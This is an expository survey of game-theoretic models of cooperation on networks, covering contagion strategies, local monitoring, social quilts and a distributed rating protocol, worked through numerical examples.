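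Having many neighbours does not in itself make cooperation harder. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) applies a result by Bernheim and Whinston on firms that compete in several markets. If every link is an identical two-player prisoner's dilemma, payoffs add up across links, and everyone sees every action, then the condition for cooperation is the same on any network as for a single pair. An agent with three neighbours gains three times as much by cheating them all, but also loses three times as much when they all punish it. The estimation game violates the assumption that payoffs add up across links, because a third unit of help is worth much less to the centre than the first.

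### A population too large for one agent to matter

In the central design, an agent deciding whether to serve needs to consider only its own rating, because its choice changes nobody else's prospects. In the star, if the centre withdraws, the leaves receive nothing. Xu and colleagues warn of a "chain effect" in which one agent's deviation eventually leads all the others to deviate. The damage depends on who deviates. Under the best uniform rule, if a single leaf quits and the centre stops giving to it, no chain follows, and the centre's payoff rises from 0.73 to 0.97 because it had been receiving more help than was worthwhile. To set incentives, a designer therefore has to compute how each deviation would affect the rest of the network and identify the dangerous ones.

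Even in a large population, agents need to know what everybody else is doing before they can rely on it. Xu and van der Schaar (2012), in *Social Norm Design for Information Exchange Systems with Limited Observations*, keep the central record and the random matching, but let each agent see only a few other agents' ratings. They also assume that agents expect no service from anyone with a bad rating. An agent then serves only if it believes that enough of the others are in good standing. When one act of service to a good client is enough to restore a bad rating, this threshold works out at

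(1 − δ)c / [δ(b − c)].

With δ = 0.8 and b = 1.5c, an agent will serve only if it believes that at least half of the others are good. If 80% are good and each agent samples three ratings, then under the paper's formula for beliefs, about 23% of agents would put the share below one half and refuse to serve. Xu and van der Schaar prove, for two kinds of belief, that the designer should then use the mildest possible punishment. They also find that letting agents see more ratings doesn't always improve the outcome.

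A network eases this problem in one respect, because an agent with two neighbours needs to know only two ratings to predict how its neighbours will treat it next period. Predicting whether they will keep complying is harder, because their compliance depends on their own neighbours.

### New partners every period

Random matching is still a common assumption. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on learning agents, uses a game in which a matching rule draws a donor and a recipient at each step.

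Ratings matter so much in these models because direct retaliation is weak. In the sharing game with a population of 1,000 and δ = 0.99, all future exchanges with one partner are worth only about 0.1, while cheating gains 1 today, so the threat of losing that partner is too weak to deter cheating. If the two agents meet every period, those exchanges are worth 99, so neighbours on a fixed network can often deter each other from cheating without ratings.

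Redrawing partners also means that an agent that meets a low-rated partner today will probably meet a high-rated one soon. Some rating rules depend on this. Under Xu and van der Schaar's rule, an agent's rating changes only when it is asked to serve a good client. If 80% of clients are good, a badly rated agent waits 1.25 periods on average for a chance to improve its rating. But if two agents are permanently linked only to each other and both ratings fall to bad, neither ever meets a good client again, so both ratings stay bad and neither agent has any reason to serve.

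This is an incentive failure, since both agents can see the ratings but cannot improve them. Zhang and colleagues use a different update rule that avoids it. Their rule also raises an agent's rating when the agent properly refuses a bad client, so two badly rated neighbours could both recover by refusing each other.

### A monitor who sees every act

On a network without a keeper of ratings, an agent may see a neighbour withhold help and have no way of finding out why.

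*Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2013) studies a setting where this problem is severe. Agents know only who their own neighbours are, see only what those neighbours do, and can't communicate. Each agent must also take the same action towards all its neighbours, so it can't punish one without hurting the others.

Suppose A, B and C are in a line, with B in the middle. In period 1, C defects while A and B cooperate. A has no link to C, so it sees only that B cooperated. In period 2, B punishes C by defecting, which also harms A. Suppose instead that C cooperated in period 1 and B cheats in period 2. In both cases, A sees only that B cooperates and then defects.

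If A relies only on its own experience, it must therefore respond to B's defection in the same way whether B is punishing C or cheating. If A punishes B, it may be punishing B for doing its duty, which makes B less willing to punish C in the first place. If A lets the defection pass, B can cheat whenever it likes and A will have to assume that C deserved punishment. Punishing B also confuses A's other neighbours, who see A defect and know nothing about B.

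Incentives suffer because A cannot observe what C did, and greater patience would not change that. Reliable information about whether C cheated in period 1 would be enough to solve the problem. The locally public signals of Xu and colleagues provide this kind of information, and later designs try to provide it through messages.

In the sharing game, B could withhold from C and keep giving to A. A would then suffer no harm, but it might learn nothing about the dispute and so be unable to help punish whoever was at fault.

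A monitor who sees everything can also use one relationship to sustain cooperation in another. Wolitzky describes this for two players who play two prisoner's dilemmas with each other, and the same arithmetic applies to one agent with two neighbours. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 per period on each link, with δ = 0.5. Losing cooperation on one link forever then means a discounted loss of 1. Suppose A would gain 0.5 by cheating B and 1.4 by cheating C. If only the cheated neighbour stops cooperating, A cooperates with B and cheats C. If both stop when A cheats either one, A would gain at most 1.9 by cheating and lose 2, so it cooperates with both. But this requires B to find out at once what A did to C.

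### A designer who knows the whole network

Local information is enough for obedient agents, but with self-interested agents it no longer is, because the incentive constraints link agents who never meet.

In the four-agent star, how much a leaf can ask of the centre depends on the other leaves, which it can't see. Suppose nobody discounts the future and one leaf gives the centre a third of a unit. If the other two leaves are inactive, the centre gets a benefit of 1 and would be willing to give this leaf a full unit in return. If the other leaves also give a third each, the centre's benefit is 2, so it will give at most 2 units in total, or two thirds of a unit to each leaf.

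A leaf can't tell from its own links that it belongs to a star, because it has one neighbour, just like an agent in an isolated pair. In a pair, the best plan is for each agent to give one unit to the other, and this works at any δ of 0.5 or more. If all three leaves follow that plan, the centre receives 3 units, worth 3 to it, and must give 3 back. It gains nothing, so it complies only if it doesn't discount the future at all.

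This failure is computational, and it is less serious than it looks. The agents together have all the necessary information, and Xu and colleagues show that neighbours can find workable amounts by repeatedly exchanging numbers.

### Where central ratings still work, and what agents can do without them

Central ratings still make sense where a central body exists to keep them. On eBay, a buyer and a seller may be thousands of miles apart and often deal only once, so a cheated buyer can do little alone. But the buyer can warn the seller's future customers by leaving a bad rating. Wolitzky points to a large literature documenting that such systems work in practice.

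Even eBay doesn't see every act, because it relies on its users' reports. Wolitzky cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of transactions in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, which suggests retaliation. A cheated buyer therefore had a reason to stay silent. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers receive ratings, probably because of this problem.

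A platform could also run ratings on a fixed network. If it saw every act on the line of A, B and C, it could tell A whether B was punishing or cheating. But seeing every act on the star would not make the centre willing to give up 3 for a benefit of 2, so the platform would also have to change those amounts.

Without a planner, agents have no shared verdict on each act and no ready-made list of how much each should give. They can still cooperate in many cases. In one of Nava and Piccione's strategies, each pair of neighbours keeps a tally of the defections on their own link. Roughly, an agent answers each unprovoked defection with one of its own, and it defects as long as it owes a defection to any neighbour. In the line example, A answers B's period-2 defection with a single defection in period 3, without needing to know why B defected, and all three cooperate again from period 4.

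If agents don't discount the future, this strategy restores full cooperation after any history, on any network and whatever the agents believe about it. For δ below 1 but sufficiently high, Nava and Piccione get the same result with a modified tally on networks without cycles. On networks with cycles, defections may keep circulating. The published version, *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (2014), covers these networks too, provided the agents give every possible network a positive probability. Everyone then cooperates as long as nobody has deviated, but according to the 2013 version, full cooperation may not return after a deviation. All these results are for games with only two actions, cooperate or defect, so they don't show how much the centre of a star should give.

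## Collective punishment without ratings

Agents can punish a cheat collectively even when nobody keeps ratings. Under what game theorists call a contagion strategy, an agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. Its later partners do the same, and the defections eventually reach the original cheat. Agents need no records or messages for this, and they needn't know who defected first, but the punishment also harms innocent agents.

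### How a defection spreads among strangers

Kandori's 1992 paper applied contagion to a hard case where agents meet in random pairs and can't recognise one another. Suppose four such agents play the sharing game, where mutual giving earns each agent 1, withholding from a giver earns 2 and mutual withholding earns 0. In period 1, A withholds from B.

In period 2, both A and B withhold. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and the other two agents keep cooperating. With probability 2/3 they each meet one of the other two, and nobody gives from period 3 on. A gets 2 in period 1 and an expected 1.33 in period 2, and gets something later only if A and B met in period 2. Cheating is worth 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ) in total and compliance is worth 1/(1 − δ), so A complies if δ is at least about 0.69. In a fixed pair, 0.5 is enough, because the cheated partner always punishes the cheat in the next period.

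In a large population, nearly every defector meets a cooperator at first, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each period. With 1,000 agents, cooperation requires a δ of about 0.93. If agents could recognise one another but each retaliated only against those who had cheated it personally, δ would have to be 0.999. Wolitzky's survey shows that, in general, (1 − δ) log N must be close to zero, where N is the number of agents. For any fixed δ, cheating becomes profitable in a large enough population because the punishment arrives too late.

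### Why a victim may go on cooperating

This threat deters defection only if victims carry it out, and they may not want to. An agent that meets its first defection early has reason to think only one other agent has defected so far. Its next partner will probably cooperate, and defecting against that partner would hasten the collapse of cooperation that still benefits the victim.

Suppose that in the four-agent group, defecting instead of cooperating raises an agent's payoff by only 0.1, whatever its partner does. A victim that cooperates for one more period gives up 0.1 for a chance that there is still a cooperator left for it to meet in the period after. This chance is worth about 0.24δ, so the victim prefers to wait if δ is above 0.41. Deterring the first defection requires a δ of only 0.21. The threat of contagion would therefore deter agents with δ = 0.9, but these agents value the future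 too much to start the contagion when a partner defects on them.

Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. Defecting becomes more attractive as more of the other agents defect. If an agent that has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion, an agent that has met a defection will therefore be willing to defect. Ellison described two ways to weaken the punishment to this point:

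- **Public randomisation.** Every agent sees the same random draw each period, and on some outcomes they all return to cooperation. With a 60% chance of a restart, the weight on next period's punishment in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.36, which is between 0.21 and 0.41.
- **Threading.** The agents treat their meetings as, say, ten separate games played in rotation. A defection affects only later rounds of the same game, which comes up every tenth period, so the relevant weight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

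Wolitzky calls the realism of these strategies debatable. They also rely on defection being the best action whatever the partner does. A buyer who receives one shoddy product still does best to buy from the next seller, who is probably honest, so contagion is hard to start among buyers and sellers. Wolitzky describes how Deb and González-Díaz get around this by opening the game with a long phase in which no deviation triggers punishment. A buyer who is supposed to stop buying after this phase can then believe that the first deviation happened long ago and that many others are stopping too.

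### How much contagion can sustain on a network

Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, works out how much agents with a given δ will contribute when each sees only its neighbours. In a simple version of the model, agent i contributes x_i, which lowers its own payoff by x_i and gives every other agent a benefit f(x_i), where f is increasing and concave. Each agent follows a grim trigger strategy, contributing a fixed amount until it sees a neighbour contribute the wrong amount, and nothing after that.

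Suppose i stops contributing. The news travels one link per period, so an agent j at distance d(i, j) stops d(i, j) periods later, and from then on i loses the benefit f(x_j). Stopping saves i its own contribution in every period. The highest contributions that agents are willing to make are the largest solution of

x_i = the sum, over all other agents j, of δ^d(i,j) × f(x_j).

Wolitzky proves that no other strategies can sustain higher average contributions on a fixed network. This is because when j contributes more, i has more to lose by cheating and will contribute more too, which gives others more to lose. The equation gives the highest level at which these contributions are consistent.

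When the network changes randomly and agents don't know who has seen whom, strategies more complicated than grim trigger can sustain slightly higher contributions. In Wolitzky's three-agent example, they raise one agent's contribution from 0.25 to 0.2505. But grim trigger achieves the highest contributions that can be sustained whatever agents know about who has seen whom. Agents are willing to pass on the punishment because, at these maximum contributions, they are indifferent between contributing and stopping, as in Ellison's solution.

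In a ring of 11 agents with f(x) = √x and δ = 0.5, each agent contributes 3.75 and receives a payoff of 15.6. If every agent could see every other, each would contribute 25, the amount that maximises total welfare, and receive a payoff of 25. Contributions rise only to 4.00 in a ring of 1,001 agents, because news takes too long to reach distant agents for their reaction to matter.

If news about every agent spreads equally well and all agents value one another's contributions equally, the network affects contributions only through what Wolitzky calls its effective contagiousness:

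the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2, ..., of δ^t × (the expected number of agents who know of a deviation within t periods).

At δ = 0.5, effective contagiousness, which counts the deviator, is about 5.9 in the ring of 11 people and 12 when all 11 see one another. Larger groups tend to contribute more per person to a good everyone can enjoy in full, because more people hear about a deviation. If members must divide the good, the fraction who hear matters instead, and larger groups tend to contribute less per person.

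Wolitzky compares agents in different positions by their centrality. Roughly, agent i is more central than agent j if i has at least as many agents within every distance as j does, i's neighbours have at least as many as j's neighbours, and so on outwards. More central agents contribute at least as much as less central ones for every δ and every benefit function, because news of their cheating reaches more agents sooner. In a line of five agents with f(x) = √x and δ = 0.5, the formula gives contributions of 1.22 at the ends, 1.70 next to them and 1.86 in the middle.

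Centrality doesn't rank every pair of agents. In Wolitzky's "bow tie" network, agent 4 links two triangles by connecting to agent 3 in one and agent 5 in the other. Agent 3 has more direct neighbours, but agent 4 has more agents within two steps. Agent 4 contributes slightly more than agent 3 at δ = 0.5, but slightly less at δ = 0.4, where quick punishment matters more.

Adding links never lowers anyone's contribution in this model. But when everyone benefits from every contribution, an agent may gain by cutting a link, since it can then contribute less while still benefiting from what others contribute. If only neighbours benefit, nobody gains by cutting a link.

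### Why closed groups do well

In Wolitzky's model, everyone who hears about a deviation can punish it. If agents instead deal with each neighbour separately, only the deviator's partners can punish the deviation, so news of it must reach them. Ali and Miller (2013) study this case in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*.

Each pair of partners meets at random times, on average λ times per unit of time, and each agent discounts the future at rate r. At each meeting, the partners agree on stakes φ, and then each chooses to work or shirk. If both work, each gets φ. In Ali and Miller's examples, an agent that shirks on a working partner gets φ + φ², so as the stakes rise, the temptation to shirk grows faster than the reward for cooperating. The highest sustainable stakes measure how much cooperation a network supports. Agents see only the dealings they take part in.

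Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are all partners of one another, with λ = 1 and r = 0.1. Ali and Miller's formulas give the following limits:

| Who punishes Ann for cheating Bob | Highest stakes |
|---|---|
| Bob alone | 10 |
| Bob, and Carol once the contagion reaches her | 13.2 |
| Bob and Carol, with Carol learning at once | 20 |

The second limit is below the third because Ann can also cheat Carol if Ann meets her before Bob does. Ali and Miller measure this opportunity by viscosity, the discounted probability that a cheat reaches another partner before the news does. Here it is λ/(r + 2λ), or about 0.48. Longer rings have higher viscosity, so a ring of four supports stakes of 11.3 and a ring of six only 10.3. In a line the limit is 10, the same as when Bob punishes alone, because Bob can reach Ann's other partner only through Ann.

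Suppose nobody can have more than d partners. Ali and Miller's main theorem is that separate cliques of d + 1 agents, in which everybody deals with everybody, then sustain the most cooperation. The argument has three steps:

1. In any equilibrium, an agent must not be able to gain by cheating each partner in turn and never cooperating again. Viscosity puts a lower limit on what this deviation would earn.
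2. On a clique, contagion strategies allow partners to raise the stakes until an agent is exactly indifferent to that deviation.
3. For a given limit on the number of partners, cliques have the lowest viscosity, because the routes from one partner to the others are as short as possible.

The November 2013 draft ends partway through the proof of the third step, though Nava's 2015 survey reports the result as established. The theorem covers equilibria in which behaviour toward each partner stays the same as long as nobody deviates. Ali and Miller acknowledge that varying the stakes according to private information might strengthen incentives, but expect such equilibria to be very hard to construct.

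### Punishments that stay local

Contagion on a connected network harms agents who never dealt with the cheat. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) looked for networks in which the damage stays close to the cheat. In their model, as Wolitzky describes it, one agent at a time gets a chance to do a favour for a neighbour. If the agent refuses, the two lose their link for good. Everybody sees this, so the model doesn't have the information problem of local monitoring.

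An agent does a favour only if it would lose at least m links by refusing, where m is 2 or more. If everyone cut off anybody who refused, agents would do favours in any network where each has m links. But the refuser's other neighbours would rather keep exchanging favours with it, so they would probably agree to forgive it. Jackson and colleagues therefore count only links that must disappear because nobody has a reason to do favours on them any longer.

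When m = 2 and A, B and C form a triangle, A does B a favour because refusing would lose A two links. The first is the link to B, which disappears if A refuses. A and B would then each have only a link to C. Since neither could lose two links by refusing C, both would refuse, and their links to C would disappear as well.

A ring of four also deters refusal, but all its links disappear after one refusal, including both links of the agent opposite the refuser. If two triangles share a single agent, a refusal in one leaves the other intact. Jackson and colleagues use the term "social quilts" for networks of small cliques joined in this way at single agents, with no larger cycles running through several cliques. In data on favours between people in rural India, they found that linked people usually had a neighbour in common, as the model predicts. Wolitzky notes that this pattern should also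 accompany higher cooperation in his own model, so the pattern doesn't show that people in rural India use local punishments.

### What one mistake does

In the earlier example of five agents in a line, suppose they all follow grim trigger. Everyone contributes in period 1, but agent 2 misreads agent 1's contribution as zero and so contributes nothing in period 2. Agents 1 and 3 see this and stop in period 3. Agent 4 stops in period 4 and agent 5 in period 5, which ends cooperation permanently even though nobody cheated.

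If each observation is wrong 1% of the time, the first mistake on this line comes after about 13 periods on average. A ring of 100 agents makes 200 observations per period, so the first mistake usually comes in period 1. Kandori suggested that this fragility may be the main reason people rarely use such norms.

Forgiveness, where agents punish for a few periods and then return to cooperation, is an obvious remedy but is difficult when each agent must treat all its neighbours alike. According to Nava, neighbours may disagree about when a punishment ends. An agent with two such neighbours can't meet both expectations, so its next action looks like a new defection to one of them, and punishments may continue indefinitely. Xue showed in 2004 that punishments of limited length can work on a line, where they die out at the ends.

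Nava and Piccione use a more general form of forgiveness, in which tallies record the defections an agent owes its neighbours and the agent defects as long as it owes any.

When agents don't discount the future, the tallies sustain cooperation whatever agents believe about the rest of the network. A cheat can't gain in the long run, because its victim answers every unprovoked defection with another. Cooperation returns because some agents always owe no defections and so cooperate. Their neighbours gradually carry out the defections they owe these agents, and the group that owes none grows until it covers the network.

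An agent that is owed 50 defections would have to cooperate through all 50, and if it discounts the future, it may not think later cooperation is worth that. Nava and Piccione therefore cap each tally at two. With the cap, debts may not cancel out around a cycle, so defections can keep circulating there.

An agent on a cycle might also expect defections to reach it from the other side, which would affect its best choice now. Nava and Piccione avoid this problem by specifying what agents believe after a deviation. An agent that sees a neighbour defect blames only that neighbour and assumes that the neighbour has no other neighbours, so it expects no defections from elsewhere. Such beliefs are possible because agents initially give every network some probability, but on an actual ring an agent may keep waiting for cooperation to resume when it never will.

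For prisoner's dilemmas, Nava and Piccione also show that grim trigger with threading can work on any network and under any beliefs. Suppose one of an agent's four neighbours defects, with the sharing game's payoffs on each link. If the agent defects at once, it gets 6 from the other three and nothing afterwards. If it waits one period, it gets 2 now and 6 next period, so it waits if δ is above 2/3. Threading with five games in rotation would lower a δ of 0.9 to 0.59, which is low enough for the agent to punish at once and high enough to deter cheating. But cooperation never returns in a game where somebody has defected.

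Public randomisation can restore cooperation on any network, a result Nava credits to a 2011 paper by Cho. All agents must see the same random signal at the same moment, so a system without a planner would still need a common source for the signal.

Agents can also coordinate by talking to their neighbours. *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* constructs an equilibrium with such communication in which cooperation resumes after any history. Nava reports such a result by Cho for networks without cycles. Relying on communication means that agents must have a reason to tell the truth. Permanent punishment removes that reason, because an agent that is about to defect forever gains nothing by warning others.

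Forgiveness can also reduce cooperation. If agents choose only between cooperating and defecting, milder punishments can often sustain cooperation when δ is high. In Wolitzky's model, however, agents contribute as much as the threat of punishment can sustain, so a milder threat lowers contributions.

### An agent who never cooperates

All these remedies assume that an agent that defects by mistake will later cooperate. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) examines what happens when some agents always defect. Agents in an anonymous population are again paired at random, and each is independently such a "bad type" with probability ε.

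Under contagion strategies, one bad type eventually ends all cooperation. Patient agents therefore get roughly the payoff from full cooperation multiplied by (1 − ε)^N, the probability that the group contains no bad types. With ε = 1%, this probability is 37% in a group of 100 and less than 1% in a group of 500. If the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, the best size is about 1/ε, or 100 agents when ε = 1%.

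More elaborate strategies can't sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous group, however patient its members are. A rational agent can always imitate a bad type, which adds one defector to the group. To deter imitation, one extra defector would have to reduce cooperation substantially. But when the number of bad types is unpredictable, groups with n and n + 1 of them are almost equally likely, so the extra defector makes little difference on average and imitation goes almost unpunished. With the sharing game's payoffs, 10,000 agents and ε = 1%, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound limits average payoffs to about 8% of what full cooperation would yield.

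The problem is that agents don't know exactly how many bad types there are. If everyone knew the number, Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient agents could still cooperate, because they would eventually detect an extra defector.

If agents can recognise one another, each pair can run its own grim trigger. A bad type then loses its partners' cooperation without affecting how they treat anyone else. This works when (1 − δ)N is small, which means each pair meets often relative to how much the agents discount the future.

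In random matching, recognition alone doesn't sustain cooperation when (1 − δ)N is large. Wolitzky's survey reports that cooperation then disappears in every equilibrium, a result that strengthens a bound in the 2020 paper. Each meeting shows an agent only whether one partner cooperated, so learning about N others takes on the order of N periods, and by then the punishment is too distant to deter anyone.

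Communication makes punishing individual defectors much faster. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners exchange blacklists of known defectors before they act, and each agent defects only against those on its list. The lists spread about as fast as contagion, so cooperation again requires only that (1 − δ) log N be small.

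## A rating protocol designed and run by neighbours

Contagion lets neighbours punish a cheat without keeping records, but it also punishes agents who did nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues keep the ratings but remove the central authority. In their design, each agent has a software or hardware module that communicates only with the modules of the agent's neighbours. Together, the modules compute how much each agent should give to each neighbour, check whether the agent did so, and pass its rating along its links. The agents still decide how much to give.

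### Ratings, recommendations and updates

Every agent has a rating from 1 (worst) to K (best). For each pair of neighbours i and j, the protocol recommends an amount σ_ij(θ) that i should give to j when j's rating is θ. This amount never falls as j's rating rises. The amounts can differ from pair to pair, so the centre of a star network and its leaves can have quite different duties. They don't depend on the giver's own rating, so an agent whose rating falls should still give its neighbours as much as before.

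At the end of each period, i's module compares what i gave each neighbour with what i should have given. An agent that gives too little to even one neighbour counts as having deviated, the same as an agent that gives nothing to anyone. If i complied, its rating rises by one level with probability β. If i deviated, its rating falls by one level with probability α. Otherwise the rating stays the same. The modules can set α and β separately for every agent and every rating.

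The protocol has a design phase, in which the modules compute these rules, and a running phase, in which the agents play the sharing game.

| | Agents | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| What they know during design | Nothing about the protocol | Their own agent's benefit function and links |
| What they do during design | Nothing | Compute the protocol by exchanging messages with neighbouring modules |
| What they know while it runs | The finished protocol, their own rating and their neighbours' ratings | Their own agent's actions and the neighbours' ratings |
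| What they do while it runs | Choose how much to give | Update their own agent's rating and send it to neighbouring modules |

On a fixed network, the modules go through the design phase only once. No module needs information about the network's size or about any links other than its own.

This design removes the confusion in the line of A, B and C, where A couldn't tell whether B was cheating C or punishing it. If C has a bad rating and B withholds from it, B's module reports that B complied, so B keeps its good rating and A has no reason to punish B.

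### When agents comply

Let b_i be the benefit that agent i receives when everybody has the top rating and follows the recommendations, and let c_i be the total amount that i then gives. Xu and colleagues prove that, with perfect monitoring, these amounts can be part of an equilibrium protocol exactly when

δb_i ≥ c_i for every agent i.

This is the condition for a fixed pair of agents, with totals over all of an agent's neighbours in place of a single benefit and cost. The equilibrium is a perfect public equilibrium, so no agent can gain by deviating after any history of ratings. To verify this, it is enough to check that no agent gains by deviating once and then returning to the rules.

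The condition is necessary because an agent can always stop giving. If everybody has the top rating and i complies forever, it gets (b_i − c_i)/(1 − δ). If it deviates, it does best to give nothing, since every deviation has the same effect on its rating and giving nothing avoids all of c_i. It then gets b_i today, and its later payoffs can't be negative because it can go on giving nothing whatever the others do. Compliance therefore requires (b_i − c_i)/(1 − δ) ≥ b_i, which simplifies to δb_i ≥ c_i. This argument doesn't depend on ratings, so any other scheme that requires the same amounts in every period needs at least as high a δ.

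To show that the condition is also sufficient, Xu and colleagues construct a protocol with only two ratings, good and bad. Neighbours give the recommended amounts to an agent with a good rating and nothing to an agent with a bad one. Both update probabilities are 1, so one deviation makes a rating bad and one period of compliance makes it good again. An agent with a bad rating must serve its neighbours for one period without being served. Its long-run payoffs are

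- with a good rating: V(good) = b_i − c_i + δV(good)
- with a bad rating: V(bad) = −c_i + δV(good)

Agent i's payoff is b_i higher if it starts a period with a good rating than with a bad one. Whatever its rating today, an agent that deviates saves c_i now but starts the next period with a bad rating instead of a good one, which lowers its payoff by δb_i. It therefore complies whenever δb_i ≥ c_i. If some of its neighbours have bad ratings, it has to give less than c_i for the same reward, so it has even more reason to comply.

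Under Kandori's labels, three periods of punishment in the two-agent sharing game lowered the required δ only to about 0.54, and reaching 0.5 took permanent punishment. A single period is enough here because the agent has to keep giving while it receives nothing. V(bad) is (δb_i − c_i)/(1 − δ), which is zero when δb_i = c_i. The agent is then no better off than if its neighbours had excluded it forever, so any harsher punishment would make it stop taking part.

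The punishment also harms only the deviator. A badly rated agent continues to give, so its neighbours lose nothing during the punishment period and even keep what they would have given to it. Two neighbours who both have bad ratings can recover by giving each other nothing, as under the update rule of Zhang and colleagues.

### How the modules agree on amounts

The theorem shows which amounts agents will accept, but the modules still have to find the ones that maximise total welfare while keeping δb_i ≥ c_i for every agent. The modules can't do this separately, because how much one leaf of a star can ask of the centre depends on how much the other leaves ask.

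Xu and colleagues use a standard technique called dual decomposition, which attaches a price to each constraint. Module i keeps a price λ_i for its own agent's incentive constraint, starting at zero. In every round, it does the following:

1. It sends λ_i to the neighbouring modules and receives their prices.
2. It chooses how much its agent should receive from each neighbour j, so as to maximise (1 + δλ_i) × (its agent's benefit) − the sum over neighbours of (1 + λ_j) × (the amount from j).
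3. It sends each neighbour's module the amount it wants from that neighbour, and adds up what the others want from its own agent.
4. It changes λ_i by w × (the total its agent has to give − δ × its agent's benefit), where w is a small step size. If the result would be negative, it sets λ_i to zero.

The modules stop when the prices barely change. A positive λ_i means that the constraint on agent i binds. Neighbours then request less from i, because each unit from i counts as 1 + λ_i in their calculations. Module i requests more for its agent, because the agent's benefit has a larger weight.

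Consider the star with three leaves from the cooperative estimation game, where receiving S units is worth 4S/(1 + S). Suppose δ is practically 1 and the step size is 0.1. The leaves' prices stay at zero throughout, because each leaf gets much more than it gives. The centre's price changes as follows:

| Round | Centre's price | Each leaf wants from the centre | The centre wants from each leaf | Centre's cost minus its benefit |
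|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |

The first row shows the optimum for obedient agents, under which the centre would quit. In each later round, the leaves' modules slightly reduce the amount they request from the centre, and the centre's module slightly increases the amount it requests from the leaves, until the centre breaks even.

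Xu and colleagues infer from the convexity of the problem that both prices and amounts converge. In the estimation game, however, an agent's benefit depends only on the total it receives, so every way of dividing a request among equally priced neighbours is equally good. If one neighbour is slightly cheaper, the module requests as much as possible from it. That can raise the neighbour's price and make the module switch to another in the next round, so the requests may jump back and forth even after the prices have nearly settled. Averaging the requests over many rounds is a common remedy. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, apply the same technique to resource allocation. They assume strictly convex costs, which rule out such ties, and suggest a modified algorithm for other cases. In the star, the centre's module can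 avoid the problem by dividing its request equally among the leaves.

### What the centre of a star will accept

The limit of the algorithm can also be worked out by hand. Let the centre give x to each leaf and each leaf give y to the centre. As δ approaches 1, the centre's constraint becomes 12y/(1 + 3y) ≥ 3x. The obedient optimum violates it, so it holds with equality at the best amounts, and x = 4y/(1 + 3y). The centre's benefit and cost then cancel out, which leaves the payoffs of the three leaves:

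W = 12x/(1 + x) − 3y = 48y/(1 + 7y) − 3y.

This is highest when (1 + 7y)² = 16, so y = 3/7. The centre gives x = 3/4 to each leaf, and welfare is 27/7, or about 3.86. With obedient agents, welfare would be 4.

Xu and colleagues define the price of anarchy as the highest welfare obedient agents could reach divided by the welfare the protocol reaches with self-interested agents. Here it is 4 ÷ (27/7) = 28/27, or about 1.037, though the paper reports 1.036. Game theorists usually calculate the price of anarchy from the worst equilibrium, which in this game is still the one in which nobody shares anything.

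The leaves get all of the welfare, 9/7 each, and the centre gets nothing. The best uniform rule produced less in total but left the centre with 0.73 and each leaf with 0.91, so the centre would prefer it. *Exchange of Services in Networks* (2015), which studies users who trade services directly with their neighbours, describes the ideal as service in proportion to contribution. The star is far from this ideal, since the centre gives 2.25 units and receives 1.29, while each leaf gives 0.43 and receives 0.75.

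A less patient centre gets a higher payoff. At δ = 0.9, it gives 0.69 to each leaf and receives 0.45 from each. Its payoff is 0.23, each leaf's is 1.18 and total welfare is 3.78. The modules maximise total welfare, so they set the centre's contribution at the most it is willing to give, which is higher when the centre is more patient.

If one leaf withholds its 0.45, the centre punishes it by giving it nothing in the next period. The leaf loses a benefit worth 1.63, or 1.47 after discounting. The other two leaves receive their usual amounts throughout, and everything returns to normal one period later. If the centre withholds from all three leaves, it saves 2.06 and loses a benefit of 2.29 in the next period. That loss is also worth 2.06 after discounting, so the centre is indifferent between giving and withholding.

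The loss grows quickly with the size of the star. With n leaves and δ close to 1, the same calculation gives a welfare of 9n/(n + 4) for n of 2 or more, compared with n + 1 for obedient agents. There is no loss with two leaves, but the price of anarchy is 1.71 with ten leaves and 3.9 with thirty. Help from the leaves can't be worth more than 4 to the centre, so the centre won't give more than 4 units in total, however many leaves depend on it. Better ratings can't change this, because any scheme with constant amounts must meet the condition that sets the limit.

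Such hubs may be common where agents choose their own links. *System and Incentive Design in Socio-technical Networks*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), extends the work on rating protocols to networks that self-interested agents form themselves. When agents produce different kinds of resources and value the variety, hub agents produce most of the resources and maintain the links to the other agents. The number of hubs grows in proportion to the population. Unlike the centre of the star, whose position is imposed, these agents become hubs voluntarily.

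### Why tit-for-tat needs more patience

Neighbours on a fixed network meet every period, so they could use tit-for-tat on each link instead of ratings. In the ring of four agents, each agent would give half a unit to each cooperating neighbour.

An agent that cheats one neighbour saves 0.5. It then loses that neighbour's half unit but still receives half a unit from the other. Its benefit falls from 2 to 4 × 0.5/1.5 = 1.33, a loss of 0.67. It complies if δ × 0.67 ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 3/4. Under the rating protocol, an agent that cheats either neighbour loses the help of both. It gives up a benefit of 2 to save at most 1, so a δ of 1/2 is enough.

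The gap arises because benefits are concave. The first half unit an agent receives is worth 1.33 and the second only 0.67. If only the neighbour it cheated withdraws, the agent loses 0.67, whichever neighbour that is. These two separate losses add up to 1.33, but the agent loses 2 if both neighbours withdraw together. If benefits were linear, the separate losses would add up to the joint loss and ratings would have no advantage in the ring, consistent with the Bernheim and Whinston result described earlier.

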